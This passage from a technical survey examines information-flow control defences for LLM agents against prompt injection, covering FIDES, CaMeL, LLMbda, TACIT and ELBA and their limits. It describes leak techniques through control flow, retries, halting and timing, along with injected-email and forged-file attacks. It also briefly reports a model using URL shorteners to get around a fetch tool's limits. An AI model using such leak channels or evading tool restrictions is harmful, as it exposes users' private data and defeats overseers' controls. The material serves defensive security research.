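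FIDES labels the choice of call separately from the arguments, so a policy could require the choice to be public too. But once the planner had read anything private, such a policy would block every call with a publicly visible effect. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference "too restrictive" for this reason. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data in Android apps, also provide a weaker guarantee than noninterference.

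Garby and colleagues object that deliberate exceptions of this kind are hard to audit, because nobody can tell from a given run whether a permitted value was an intended exception or a real leak. They add that explicit secrecy is weakest where data can become instructions, as it can in an agent, and that leaks through control flow can then be made efficient. For example, 54 yes-or-no choices are enough to encode any 16-digit card number. But someone has to make the agent encode the number, so the objection is most serious when an attacker can influence the planner, and less serious when the planner never sees untrusted text.

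The proof for FIDES also treats the model as a deterministic function, although most agents sample their answers at random.

### The branch not taken

Even a monitor that tries to track indirect flows can miss some. The textbook example, which goes back to Fenton (1974) and Denning, has a secret x and two public variables, y and z:

```
y = true
z = true
if x:  y = false
if y:  z = false
print z
```

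Suppose a monitor marks a variable as secret whenever the program changes it inside a branch with a secret condition. The table shows the two possible runs.

| Secret x | After the first "if" | After the second "if" | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | y = false, secret | z = true, public | true |
| false | y = true, public | z = false, public | false |

In both runs, z ends up equal to x but still counts as public. When x is true, the information reaches z because the program leaves z unchanged, so the monitor has no step to react to.

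CaMeL's interpreter blocks a message sent from inside a branch with a secret condition, but Garby and colleagues found that it left a gap by raising the labels of variables only on the branch it ran.

A standard remedy is to halt any program that tries to change a public variable inside a secret branch. If x is true, the program above halts at `y = false` and prints nothing. If x is false, it prints "false" as before. An outsider can still tell the two cases apart, but only because one run halted. Researchers use the term "termination-insensitive" for a guarantee that allows this kind of leak.

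LLMbda, the language Garby and colleagues designed, applies the same remedy to conversations, since a conversation with a model can store information as a variable can. In one example, a program asks the model to remember that x is false, then, if a secret is true, asks it to set x to true, and then asks for the value of x. LLMbda halts the program before the second request, because code whose execution depends on a secret may not add to a public conversation.

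CaMeL has another gap. It tracks labels inside its interpreter, but an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter starts a new attempt when a plan fails. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt may depend on a secret, yet the new attempt starts with no labels from the old one. Each retry can therefore leak one bit of the secret, and repeated retries can leak all of it. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes back to the model, which reduces the risk but gives no formal guarantee. CaMeL has no soundness theorem comparable to the one for LLMbda, and its developers call formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work.

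### What Garby and colleagues proved about LLMbda

Garby and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove that every LLMbda program has a probabilistic form of noninterference. This includes programs that prompt a model for code and then run it, so the guarantee doesn't depend on a particular agent design. LLMbda runs generated code under the label of the conversation that produced it, and nothing the code computes can have a less restrictive label. The proof holds whatever the model writes.

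The property has to allow for both random answers and runs that never finish. Suppose an outsider sees a program answer yes or no, with these probabilities for three possible secrets:

| Secret | Yes | No | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 70% | 10% |

For any two secrets, the property requires a single distribution that gives each answer at least as much probability as either secret does. For A and B, the distribution would need at least 50% for yes and 40% for no. These add up to 90%, so such a distribution exists, and the difference between A and B could come entirely from unfinished runs. For A and C, it would need at least 50% and 70%, which add up to more than 100%, so a program with these probabilities would violate the property.

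The property also limits how much the visible results can differ. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities of a visible result q under two secrets, and let u(μ) and u(ν) be the probabilities that the run produces no result. Then

```
½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)|  ≤  ½ (u(μ) + u(ν))
```

If the program always finishes, the right-hand side is zero, so the outsider sees exactly the same probabilities whatever the secret is. If 2% of runs fail to finish under each secret, the probabilities differ by at most 0.02.

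The proof uses an imaginary second interpreter. As soon as a label puts a computation out of the outsider's sight, this interpreter skips the computation and continues with an empty placeholder. It has two useful features:

- Its results are the same for both secrets, because it never computes with them.
- It produces each visible result at least as often as the real interpreter, because a computation it skips can't get stuck.

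Its results therefore supply the single distribution that the property requires.

Such a theorem would be much less useful if the software didn't follow the rules on paper. The LLMbda interpreter that runs the agents is itself written in Lean, and Garby and colleagues proved that it produces results with the probabilities given by the formal rules. The proof assumes that each answer from the model is an independent draw from a fixed distribution that depends only on the conversation so far. It does not cover the code that contacts the model over the network.

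### Endorsement that keeps secrets secret

Some tasks need exceptions to the information-flow rules. In one LLMbda example, an agent replies to an email and puts the email's category in the subject line. A quarantined model picks the category from a short list, but its answer is untrusted, and the email tool accepts only trusted subjects. The program therefore has to endorse the category, which means marking it as trusted.

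A careless endorsement operation could replace the whole label and so turn private data into public data. In LLMbda, endorsement changes only the integrity part:

```
(untrusted, secret)  →  (trusted, secret)
```

A second theorem shows that this is enough to protect secrets, however often a program endorses data and even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. For example, if the email was private, its category still can't appear in a public post.

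The theorem doesn't protect integrity in the same way, because endorsement exists to relax it. Both successful attacks on RANDORI relied on endorsed data. The proof works for any two independent parts of a label, so swapping confidentiality and integrity shows that declassification weakens confidentiality but leaves integrity intact.

### What the LLMbda theorems assume about tools and labels

Garby and colleagues call the guarantee unconditional for plans without endorsements, because even a plan written by a fully compromised model must pass the tools' checks. But the guarantee still depends on the tools' developers to label every source correctly and put a check on every sensitive action.

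The theorems also assume that all data sources are inside the program. RANDORI's bank was a simulation written in LLMbda, and Garby and colleagues list this as a limitation. The assumption matters when a run halts, because in the formal model an outsider sees no result from a halted run, but a real email sent before the halt stays sent. For example, a program could publicly post the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and after each post run a check that halts the program if the number equals a secret. The last number posted would then reveal the whole secret. An LLMbda agent with real tools could therefore leak more than one bit by halting.

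### TACIT: the model as a possible adversary

Costa and colleagues treat the model as part of the trusted configuration and guard against the data it reads. For TACIT, Odersky and colleagues assume that the cloud-hosted model behind the agent may be cooperating with an attacker and that even the user's request may be hostile. They trust the Scala compiler, a library of permitted operations, the software that runs the checked code and, if needed, a second model on a local computer.

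In TACIT, a confidential file reaches the agent's code inside a wrapper called `Classified`, which accepts only functions without outside effects. In simplified notation:

```
secret.map(text => text.length)                    accepted
secret.map(text => { file.write(text); text })     rejected
```

The accepted function's result is wrapped too. If the agent prints it, the user sees the real value on a separate channel, while the model receives only `Classified(****)`. The agent can also send a wrapped document to the local model for a summary, which comes back wrapped. The company hosting the main model therefore never receives the confidential text. FIDES isn't designed to provide this protection, because it treats the model as trusted.

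The two-variable leak doesn't work in TACIT. Any branch that depends on the secret has to be inside a function given to the wrapper, and the compiler rejects functions that change variables outside themselves. The compiler checks the code before it runs, so the check also covers branches that the run won't take. Errors could also leak information, so TACIT converts them into ordinary values that can stay in the wrapper.

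In 262 trials with two models, no secret appeared in the agent's output when the files were wrapped. Without the wrapper, one of the models, MiniMax M2.5, leaked secrets in eight of the 11 tasks in which the user's own request was malicious.

TACIT prevents leaks better than it prevents manipulation. Injected text can still influence which permitted actions the agent takes. The compiler also can't check outside programs the agent starts, such as the version-control tool git, so Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox. Library authors can exempt their own code from the restrictions, but then they have to verify it themselves.

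The formal argument isn't complete either. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the type system TACIT builds on. But when Odersky and colleagues described TACIT in March 2026, they had not yet proved that the restricted form of Scala used for agents has all the properties they want.

### ELBA: guarantees inherited from Haskell

In ELBA, a more general approach, Zhou and colleagues prove that any property Haskell's types guarantee for every program also holds for programs that call a model, provided the compiler checks the model's code before it runs. The proof replaces each call to the model with an ordinary function that requests code, checks it and runs it. The generated code may call the model again, so the proof assumes a limit on how deeply calls can be nested and works outwards from the innermost call. The theorem can also cover hyperproperties, which are properties of whole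 sets of runs.

One example is an agent that compiles a bibliography. Every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The function that writes entries accepts only values of a special type, and only the function that fetches records from DBLP can create values of that type. The agent can sort and filter the records but can't invent one. In a test, none of its 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search.

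ELBA tracks labels with LIO, a library that has its own soundness proofs. LIO lets a sub-agent read untrusted data in isolation and return a sealed result, so the main program's label doesn't change. Unlike the quarantined model in the dual-LLM pattern, the sub-agent can still use any tool its own label permits.

Zhou and colleagues stress that the developer's surrounding code, including the retry logic, must also be in Haskell. This requirement addresses the kind of gap that Garby and colleagues found at the edge of CaMeL. ELBA automatically retries only code that the compiler has rejected, before any tool has run. A policy block during the run doesn't trigger a new attempt, so an attacker can't use blocks and automatic retries to extract a secret bit by bit.

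The theorem's proof is on paper and treats the model as a fixed function. Zhou and colleagues argue that randomness doesn't affect the properties they consider. Garby and colleagues include randomness in their theorem and have a machine-checked proof, and they point out that neither TACIT nor ELBA has one for the complete agent system. However, their language, LLMbda, is new, and models haven't seen it in training. Scala and Haskell have mature compilers and many libraries, so developers may find TACIT and ELBA easier to adopt even though their formal guarantees are less complete.

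### Timing and other side channels

None of these proofs covers the time an agent takes. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the length of network packets from their model. In the ELBA proof, a run consists only of its visible tool calls, and in the LLMbda proof, the outcome consists only of the final conversation and result.

Odersky and colleagues describe how a timing leak could occur in TACIT. A function that processes classified data could take longer when a secret bit is 1 than when it is 0. The compiler would accept the function because it doesn't write or send anything. If the agent sent one public message before the computation and another after it, the recipient could estimate the bit from the delay between them.

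## Who sets the labels, the policies and the exceptions?

All these guarantees depend on somebody writing correct labels and policies. Information-flow control replaces the list of permitted actions with labels for data sources, policies for tools, and rules about who may make exceptions.

### Three kinds of work for one email assistant

The refined allow-list for the Project X task fixes the search term and the manager's address. If the user then wants a summary of Project Y sent to a colleague, someone has to write a new list. With labels, the work looks like this:

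| Work | What someone has to decide for this assistant | Who is likely to do it | What a mistake can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for sources | Who could have written each email, file or web page, and who may read it | Developers of the mail, file and search tools | The engine treats a stranger's text as trusted, or private text as public |
| Policies for tools | Which labels a call must have before the assistant sends an email or a search query | Developer of the assistant, or the user's employer | A harmful call goes through, or ordinary work stops |
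| Exceptions | Whether the manager may read a summary of emails the manager never received | The user | A leak or an injection gets past the other two |

The labels and policies don't mention Project X, so they also work for Project Y. They take more work when the assistant gains sources and tools, but not when it takes on more tasks. Exceptions, however, depend on the task. The colleague may not have received the Project Y emails either, so the user has to decide again whether to allow an exception.

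Even the one-time work can be considerable. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels to ready-made tools. For each tool, a developer has to describe the structure of the output, write a function that works out the result's label, and write a policy or choose a built-in one. Tools usually come in groups, from servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard behind GitHub's connector. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) collected 538 tools from 36 such servers, or about 15 per server. At three pieces of configuration per tool, an average server would need about 45.

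CaMeL uses a separate policy for each tool. Tallam and Miller, who propose changes to make CaMeL practical for large companies, expect this to lead to duplicated and inconsistent rules once a company has hundreds of tools. They recommend a declarative policy language such as Rego, with shared modules for common rules like "share only within the company". Microsoft's prototype uses Rego.

Some of the information needed to set labels and policies could come with the tools. MCP lets developers attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool: whether it only reads, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it reaches outside systems. Microsoft suggests deriving default policies and labels from these hints. For example, a tool that only reads from a closed system could always run, and anything from an outside system would count as untrusted. But many servers come without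 hints, and a malicious server can describe a tool that deletes files as read-only, as the standard's maintainers explain on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026). In March 2026, they were considering five proposals for more annotations, including trust and sensitivity labels that GitHub and OpenAI had drafted together.

A language model can also classify tools, but not reliably enough to do it alone. Yan gave Claude Sonnet 5 the names, descriptions and input formats of 100 tools, many chosen because they were ambiguous or risky. The model agreed with human annotators on the main action for 90.0% of the tools, on the full set of actions for 69.0%, and on data sensitivity for 77.8%.

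Users set few of the labels, policies and exceptions themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let users influence an agent's permissions. In those with security labels, users often label their own request but not outside data or tools. The review excludes CaMeL and FIDES because their designers fix the policies for everyone. A fixed policy might let the agent send passport details only to recognised airlines, which wouldn't suit someone who books through a specialist agency or someone who never wants to share those details. But Willison is "deeply nervous" about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. He has worked on application security for two decades and still finds Amazon's cloud permissions confusing.

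### Labels and policies in Microsoft's products

Microsoft described in 2026 how it built information-flow control into existing software. The labels travel in a metadata field that MCP already provides for tool calls and results, so programs that don't recognise labels can ignore them. A call can have one label overall and a different one for a single argument, such as the text of a message.

GitHub's MCP server labels its results if the user turns the option on. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has an experimental option that keeps one label for the whole conversation, as in the labelled agent loop. It enforces policies only for selected GitHub tools and doesn't yet support other servers.

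The Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, has broader support, which is also experimental. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that developers label the data their tools return and declare what each tool accepts. By default, the framework applies the dual-LLM pattern to untrusted results. When a call violates a policy, the framework blocks it or asks a person, depending on the developer's configuration.

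A tool without a label counts as trusted and public. Suppose an agent that sorts bug reports can read files and post public comments, and its developer forgets to mark the files as private. If an injected instruction makes the agent post a file of passwords, the engine treats the file as public and allows the comment. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. MCP's defaults are more cautious, since a tool without hints counts as potentially destructive and open to the outside world.

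### A policy for a channel message

Microsoft's sample policy for posting in a Teams channel shows what a tool developer has to write. In simplified notation:

```
readers = people permitted to read the message text
members = current members of the channel
missing = members − readers

if the conversation is trusted:    allow
else if missing is empty:          allow
else if missing has been computed: ask the user
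else:                              deny
```

Suppose an agent wants to post the date of a product launch. The conversation is untrusted, and the text has two permitted readers, Alex and Priya. The first rule doesn't apply, so the engine looks up the channel's members in Teams. If only Alex and Priya are members, the agent can post the message. If Marco joined this morning, `missing` contains Marco, and the engine asks the user, with a warning that lists everyone who would gain access to the text. The last rule applies if, for example, the engine can't retrieve the member list.

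An allow-list could include the channel, but it would still permit the message after Marco joined. The policy uses the membership list that Teams already keeps, so nobody has to maintain a second one.

### What a label by origin gets wrong

A label based on origin depends on where the text is stored or who posted it, which may not show who wrote it. GitHub's systems also differ in how they label issues in private repositories. Microsoft describes GitHub's server as labelling both files and issues from private repositories as trusted. But according to the notes for a May 2026 version of the labelling code, in pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), files are trusted because only collaborators can change them, while issues are always untrusted because an attacker might have written them. According to GitHub's reference page, its Agentic Workflows give every item in a private repository the "approved" level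 and apply no filter there unless the project's owner sets one.

Even the more careful version fails if a collaborator copies a customer's email into a private file. The system would trust the file, including any instruction hidden in the email, so the trusted-action policy would allow a harmful call. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account could also give instructions that the system trusts because, as GitHub Next acknowledges, it would still label that account's comments as approved.

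A user's inbox is private, but anyone can write to it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) includes an email that looks like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring. The email tells the assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside "compliance" system. In tests, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. A system that labelled everything in the inbox as trusted would not have stopped the attack.

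Labels by origin can also be too strict. GitHub may classify a contractor as an outsider even though they work closely with the team, so it lets project owners list trusted users, blocked users, and tags that raise or lower an item's trust. An organisation can maintain these lists centrally for all its projects. Someone has to keep them current, or a former contractor's text will still be treated as trusted.

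### Data-flow rules in other companies' products

Other companies have put rules about data flow into products without asking anyone to label individual documents. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design for an agent in its browser. For each task, a gating function decides which websites the agent may read and which of those it may also click and type on. Data from the readable sites can go only to the sites where the agent may act. The function doesn't receive web content, so text on a page can't directly cause it to add a site. The first version tracks only the sites where the agent may act.

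OpenAI concentrates on leaks through web addresses. Its Safe Url mechanism checks outgoing requests for information from the conversation. If it finds any, ChatGPT either blocks the request or shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation. A user may also get a warning before opening a link that OpenAI can't verify as public and previously seen.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier behind auto mode has rules that distinguish secrets from other confidential information and specify where each may go. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier checks whether the destination is public. This check could have caught the GitHub leak without labels, but it relies on a model's judgement. After Anthropic hardened the classifier, it still missed 7% of synthetic attacks designed to find its weaknesses, down from 12%.

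### Exceptions that attackers can't trigger

Labels in the labelled loop only become stricter, so every usable system needs exceptions that raise trust (endorsement) or widen access (declassification). If injected text could trigger either kind of exception, an attacker could ask for one. The Teams policy prevents this by requiring a trusted conversation for any declassification that the user hasn't approved.

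Maintainers of a GitHub project can endorse an issue by adding a chosen tag to it. If the project has enabled the option, they can also use an emoji reaction. By default, only a thumbs-up or a heart from an account at the "approved" level or above counts, so an attacker can't endorse an issue from a new account. A maintainer's thumbs-down overrides any endorsement, and nobody can endorse content from a blocked user. The emoji method is convenient but risky, because people also use a thumbs-up to agree with a comment or thank its author. A maintainer who does this out of habit may endorse an instruction hidden in the text.

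Tallam and Miller propose an exception for files that users upload. The system would tag every value from such a file and keep it out of irreversible actions unless someone with special privileges grants an exception.

Endorsement is also easier for a person to judge in advance than declassification. PRUDENTIA, an agent built on FIDES, can ask the user to endorse data but not to declassify it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* explains that whether to release private information depends heavily on the situation, so a person should approve the particular call. Alex might let Priya but not Marco see a draft, and declassifying it once for everyone would let Marco read it too. Endorsement doesn't have this problem because it doesn't change who may read the data, as Garby and colleagues proved for LLMbda.

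### Users who approve everything

All these systems refer some decisions to a person. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is better evidence of it. Testers refused about 17% of them early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

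Many users also avoid the requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't make the command's effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

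Approving something repeatedly doesn't show that users want it. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. A system that turns such a habit into a permanent rule is risky, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options silently widen what the agent may do.

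Yan tested 113 people with no professional software background to see whether setting rules in advance works better. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, a second relied on a model's review, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

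The third group had fewer requests to answer, 10.9 on average instead of 18.0, but it blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unrequested behaviour than the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the model's review. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The study had no attacker and no data labels, and the three designs differed in several ways. Still, it suggests that a data-flow policy won't protect people much if its usual response is to ask them.

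### Counting the approvals

Microsoft's researchers therefore argue that tests should measure how often an agent needs a person. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, defines two measures. Let vᵢ be the number of tool calls in the agent's run on task i that fail the policy check and so need approval. Then

```
approval load        = sum of vᵢ over the tasks the agent completes
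completion rate at k = share of all tasks completed with vᵢ ≤ k
```

At k = 0, the agent works alone. With no limit on k, the second measure is the ordinary completion rate. Earlier studies compared protected agents at k = 0 with unprotected agents that never had to ask for approval. In practice, many companies require approval for an unprotected agent's consequential calls, so the comparison made protected agents look worse than they would have against unprotected agents under those rules.

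In one of the paper's examples, an untrusted email contains a to-do list of ten items, each of which needs a consequential tool call. If the agent reads the email without the user's endorsement, the conversation becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can complete all ten items after that one decision, so v falls from ten to one.

PRUDENTIA can request such an endorsement. It has access to the policies and its conversation's label, and before opening a hidden variable, it must state why it needs the contents and which calls it plans to make next. If it only needs to show the contents to the user, it can open the variable without requesting an endorsement, because no later call will need a trusted conversation.

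The table shows AgentDojo results without attacks, averaged over five repetitions. Each cell gives the completion rate with no approvals, then the approval load. The ordinary agent asks for approval before every consequential call.

| Model | Ordinary agent | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% / 59.4 | 50.3% / 7.8 | 42.5% / 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 24.3% / 48.2 | 50.1% / 18.8 | 59.1% / 16.4 |
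| o4-mini | 32.8% / 48.6 | 53.2% / 36.8 | 59.4% / 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% / 52.0 | 57.1% / 41.3 | 72.7% / 7.3 |

In the paper's main results, which use o3-mini and o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9 percentage points more tasks without any. The appendix gives a larger gain for GPT-5, where it needed less than a fifth as many approvals as FIDES and completed 15.6 percentage points more tasks without any. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA did worse than FIDES on both measures, so the extra planning seems to need a capable model. PRUDENTIA also used three to six times as many input tokens as FIDES with o4-mini, although most were cached and therefore cheaper.

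The approval load covers only completed tasks, so failing at tasks that need approvals lowers it. This may partly explain FIDES's low figure with GPT-4o, since FIDES completed only 56.3% of the tasks even with unlimited approvals, compared with 61.4% for PRUDENTIA.

A more serious limitation is that the paper assumes people make the right decision each time. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to the to-do email and the user endorses the email without noticing, the agent treats that item as trusted too. With separate approvals, the user would have another chance to refuse it, but only after ten routine requests. Reviewing the whole email carefully once may well be safer than making eleven hurried decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they review but only 3% of individual requests, though they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

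Tallam and Miller would reduce the number of requests by sorting actions into three tiers of risk:

- **Green:** reading public or openly shared data needs only a basic check of its origin.
- **Yellow:** changes within the user's own environment, such as moving a file to a shared folder, need a quick confirmation if any argument is untrusted.
- **Red:** irreversible or externally visible actions, such as sending an email or transferring money, need the full policy check and multi-factor approval, for example with a code from the user's phone.

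They didn't test these tiers with CaMeL, and they based their estimate that such a scheme would preserve over 90% of legitimate work on other access-control systems. The tiers would interrupt the Project X assistant's user more often than the Teams policy does, because sending email is always in the red tier. The user would have to approve the summary with a second factor even if the manager had already received every message in it.

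## Which harms can these rules not express?

Suppose every label in the Project X assistant is correct, the manager may read all the emails, and the user approves the summary before it goes out. The assistant writes in the summary that the project is on schedule, but according to the emails it is six weeks late. The message breaks no rule, because the assistant used a permitted tool to send permitted data to a permitted reader.

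A policy engine can act only on what its rules can refer to: the tool, simple properties of the arguments, the labels and the recorded history. Call all of this v(x) for a case x. If v(x) = v(y), every rule in the language treats x and y alike. A harmful case can therefore get through for three reasons:

- Inexpressible: v is the same for the harmful case and a harmless one, even if every label and record is accurate. The difference lies in something the language has no term for, such as whether a sentence is true.
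- Unobservable: accurate labels and records would tell the two cases apart, but the ones the engine has do not.
- Unwritten: the engine could tell the cases apart, but nobody wrote the necessary rule, label or description of a tool.

If no one has written a rule against a harm, someone can write one. If the engine can't observe the harm, it needs better records. If the rule language can't express the harm, the fix is a richer language or a different kind of check. Which of these applies depends on the language. For example, a cap on total refunds can be written as an invariant but not with labels alone.

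### False content in a permitted flow

An email that tricks a quarantined model into writing an empty summary does harm without changing any tool call. So does one of AgentDojo's travel attacks, in which planted text makes the agent tell the user that a certain place is gorgeous and worth a visit. Costa and colleagues did not count this attack as a real success, and they state that FIDES does not protect against it.

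They mention two remedies. The application could mark the recommendation as untrusted on the screen, since it still has that label, or it could refuse to show untrusted text at all. Refusing would make the agent much less useful, because most of the travel tasks need a model to read untrusted text.

Marking the text as untrusted takes little effort but doesn't tell the user much. In one worked example for FIDES, a user wants to know what guests think of a Paris hotel and asks for a room if the hotel's rating is above 4. The planner reads only a yes-or-no answer about the rating, and a summary of the reviews goes into the final message through a variable. The whole summary is labeled untrusted whether real guests or a competitor wrote the reviews, so the user learns only that strangers wrote them, which is true of nearly all hotel reviews.

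Restricting the form of an answer doesn't make it true. In the LLMbda program that puts an email's category in the subject line, an attacker can't add any text but can still get the email filed under the wrong category.

Sometimes the origin of a text is a good enough guide to its truth. In one office task, the user asks for a password reset link from the mailbox, where an outsider could have sent a fake one. FIDES failed this task because its planner couldn't distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. Costa and colleagues suggest a planner that knows the labels and returns only links from trusted addresses, which mail servers can authenticate. A rule could therefore block a fake link from a stranger, but that rule is still unwritten. These rules cannot express the harm of a false progress report from a trusted colleague, because a label that correctly names the colleague is no evidence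 about the project.

### A payment that a document directs

Both attacks that got past RANDORI, the LLMbda agent, replaced a file that the user had told the agent to follow when making a payment. Garby and colleagues consider such attacks outside the scope of information-flow control, because the agent would have to judge from the wording that the request is suspicious. The only data-flow rule that would block them is one that forbids endorsing any untrusted file, but this also makes three of the suite's 16 tasks impossible, because they require the agent to read a file and act on it.

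Garby and colleagues add that four independent systems fail on the same few cases, and they take this as a sign of a general limit. The agreement is looser than it sounds, because the systems share two cases between them:

| System | Payment directed by a document | Hotel reviews quoted word for word |
|---|---|---|
| RANDORI | succeeded twice | not tested |
| CaMeL | succeeded once, outside its threat model | recorded once |
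| TACIT | no success recorded | recorded once |
| FIDES | no success recorded | discounted as outside its policies |

The payment case appears only in RANDORI and CaMeL. In TACIT's one recorded failure, the user asked for a room at one hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but included the recommendation when it quoted the reviews. The slanted content reached the user through a permitted flow, and nobody lost any money.

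The benchmark may partly explain FIDES's clean record. Its payment policy checked only whether the choice of call was trusted and ignored the labels on the arguments. In principle, the policy would have allowed a payment to an account that the quarantined model had extracted from a forged bill. A rule that also checks the account would close this gap, so this harm can be expressed, although the policy did not cover it.

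A rule might also be able to express the harm in the RANDORI case. The harm arose because an attacker had rewritten a file, and "follow payment instructions only in files that outsiders cannot change" is an ordinary integrity rule. The harm was unobservable because the engine had no record of who last changed the file. A signature from whoever issued the bill would supply the missing information.

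Signatures don't help if the real landlord adds $100 to a real bill. The bill comes from the person the user thinks sent it, so its label is correct. An invariant could cap the payment, but it would treat honest and padded bills below the cap the same way.

### A permitted reader and the wrong purpose

The permitted-readers policy checks who will receive data, but not the purpose of sending it. Suppose Alex's manager, Dana, needs to know about Alex's back operation to arrange sick leave. The doctor's letter has the permitted readers {Alex, Dana}, so Alex's agent may send it to her. Months later, Alex asks the agent to send Dana a promotion application, and the agent mentions the operation to explain a quiet quarter. The policy allows both messages, because Dana is the only recipient of each and {Dana} ⊆ {Alex, Dana}.

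The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a richer test in 2004, called contextual integrity. In this account, each social setting has its own norms for sharing information, and a flow violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. A norm has five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared, such as confidentiality or consent. In 2006, Nissenbaum and the computer scientists Adam Barth, Anupam Datta and John Mitchell expressed such norms in temporal logic.

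Much of this would fit into labels. Reader sets already cover the recipient. Denning's labels for medical and financial records cover the type, and a further part could name the person concerned. The terms are harder. An engine could treat the user's current request as the purpose and apply a rule like this:

```
allow  health information about Alex  to go to  Dana
when   the current task = arranging sick leave
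```

The contextual integrity rule would have kept the operation out of the promotion application. But someone or something has to decide which task the agent is working on and which sentences are about health. If a language model does this, the rule is only as reliable as the model, and in Yan's test a model often disagreed with people about how sensitive data was. The engine also can't observe what Dana does with the letter once she has it. If she remembers the operation when she decides on the promotion, the information is being used for a different purpose, but this happens after the last tool call.

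### Permitted disclosures that add up

Suppose a company lets an agent release average salaries for any group of at least five people. Marco asks for the average of a team of ten and gets $52,000. Then he asks for the average of the same team without Sam, and gets $50,000. Both answers follow the rule, but together they reveal Sam's salary:

```
10 × $52,000 − 9 × $50,000 = $70,000
```

Information-flow labels can't prevent an agent from revealing a secret by combining public facts. Combined data gets the join of its inputs' labels, which is no stricter than those labels require. If A ⊑ public and B ⊑ public, then A ⊔ B ⊑ public, so the combination can't have a label stricter than public.

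A rule that takes earlier answers into account can do better. The engine could record every group it has answered for and refuse a question whose answer, combined with earlier ones, would isolate one person. The screen-based version of FIDES has a cruder rule of this type, which limits each hidden variable to five uses without working out what those disclosures reveal together.

Such a rule covers only the disclosures in its own record. Marco could ask Alex's agent for one average and Priya's agent for the other, or he could already have seen one in a staff newsletter. In either case, an agent couldn't observe the harm even with a perfect record of its own history.

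Repeated runs create the same problem for the formal guarantees. A termination-insensitive guarantee can let each run leak one bit through whether it finishes. This matters little if a person starts each run by hand, but if a company's agent starts a run for each incoming email, the sender controls the number of runs. A four-digit code contains log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, so 14 runs could be enough to reveal it if the sender can tell which ones finished. A limit on runs per sender would slow the leak, but whoever writes the rules would have to anticipate the attack to include one.

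### Effects that nobody described

Labels are correct only if somebody has listed what each tool reads and writes. In the labelled loop, everything a tool f writes should receive the same label as its result, but the program relabels only the items on a list, W(f), of what the tool may write. Suppose a tool saves reports and also copies the first line of each one to a shared log, but W(f) omits the log:

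1. The agent saves a private report. The tool copies the first line to the log, which is still labelled public.
2. In a later run, the agent reads the log, and the conversation remains public.
3. The agent posts the line on a public site, and the permitted-readers policy allows it.

Every check in this example works as designed. The harm happens because the written rules don't cover it, and a correct list would have prevented it. But a company often can't inspect a tool that another firm runs, and that firm may change the tool without notice. In that case, the company can't observe the tool's effect.

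Shortened web addresses cause a similar problem. A short address doesn't show where it leads, so a rule that examines only the text of the address can't tell a forbidden site from a permitted one. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour that the company wanted to prevent, including Claude's use of URL shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. Anthropic gives few details.

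Odersky and colleagues cite two attacks that used trusted channels. The security researcher Johann Rehberger extracted users' data through Anthropic's own file interface, and Check Point ran commands without the user's knowledge through settings in a malicious code repository. A rule that permits destinations by server name can't distinguish one customer's account on that server from another's.

For the outside programs that TACIT can't check, Odersky and colleagues recommend a short list of specific commands and a sandbox. The sandbox limits the damage from effects that nobody described, but they explain that it can't replace flow rules, which cover how information moves between permitted operations. For example, if an agent reads a private file and sends its contents to the company that hosts the model, the sandbox may permit both steps.

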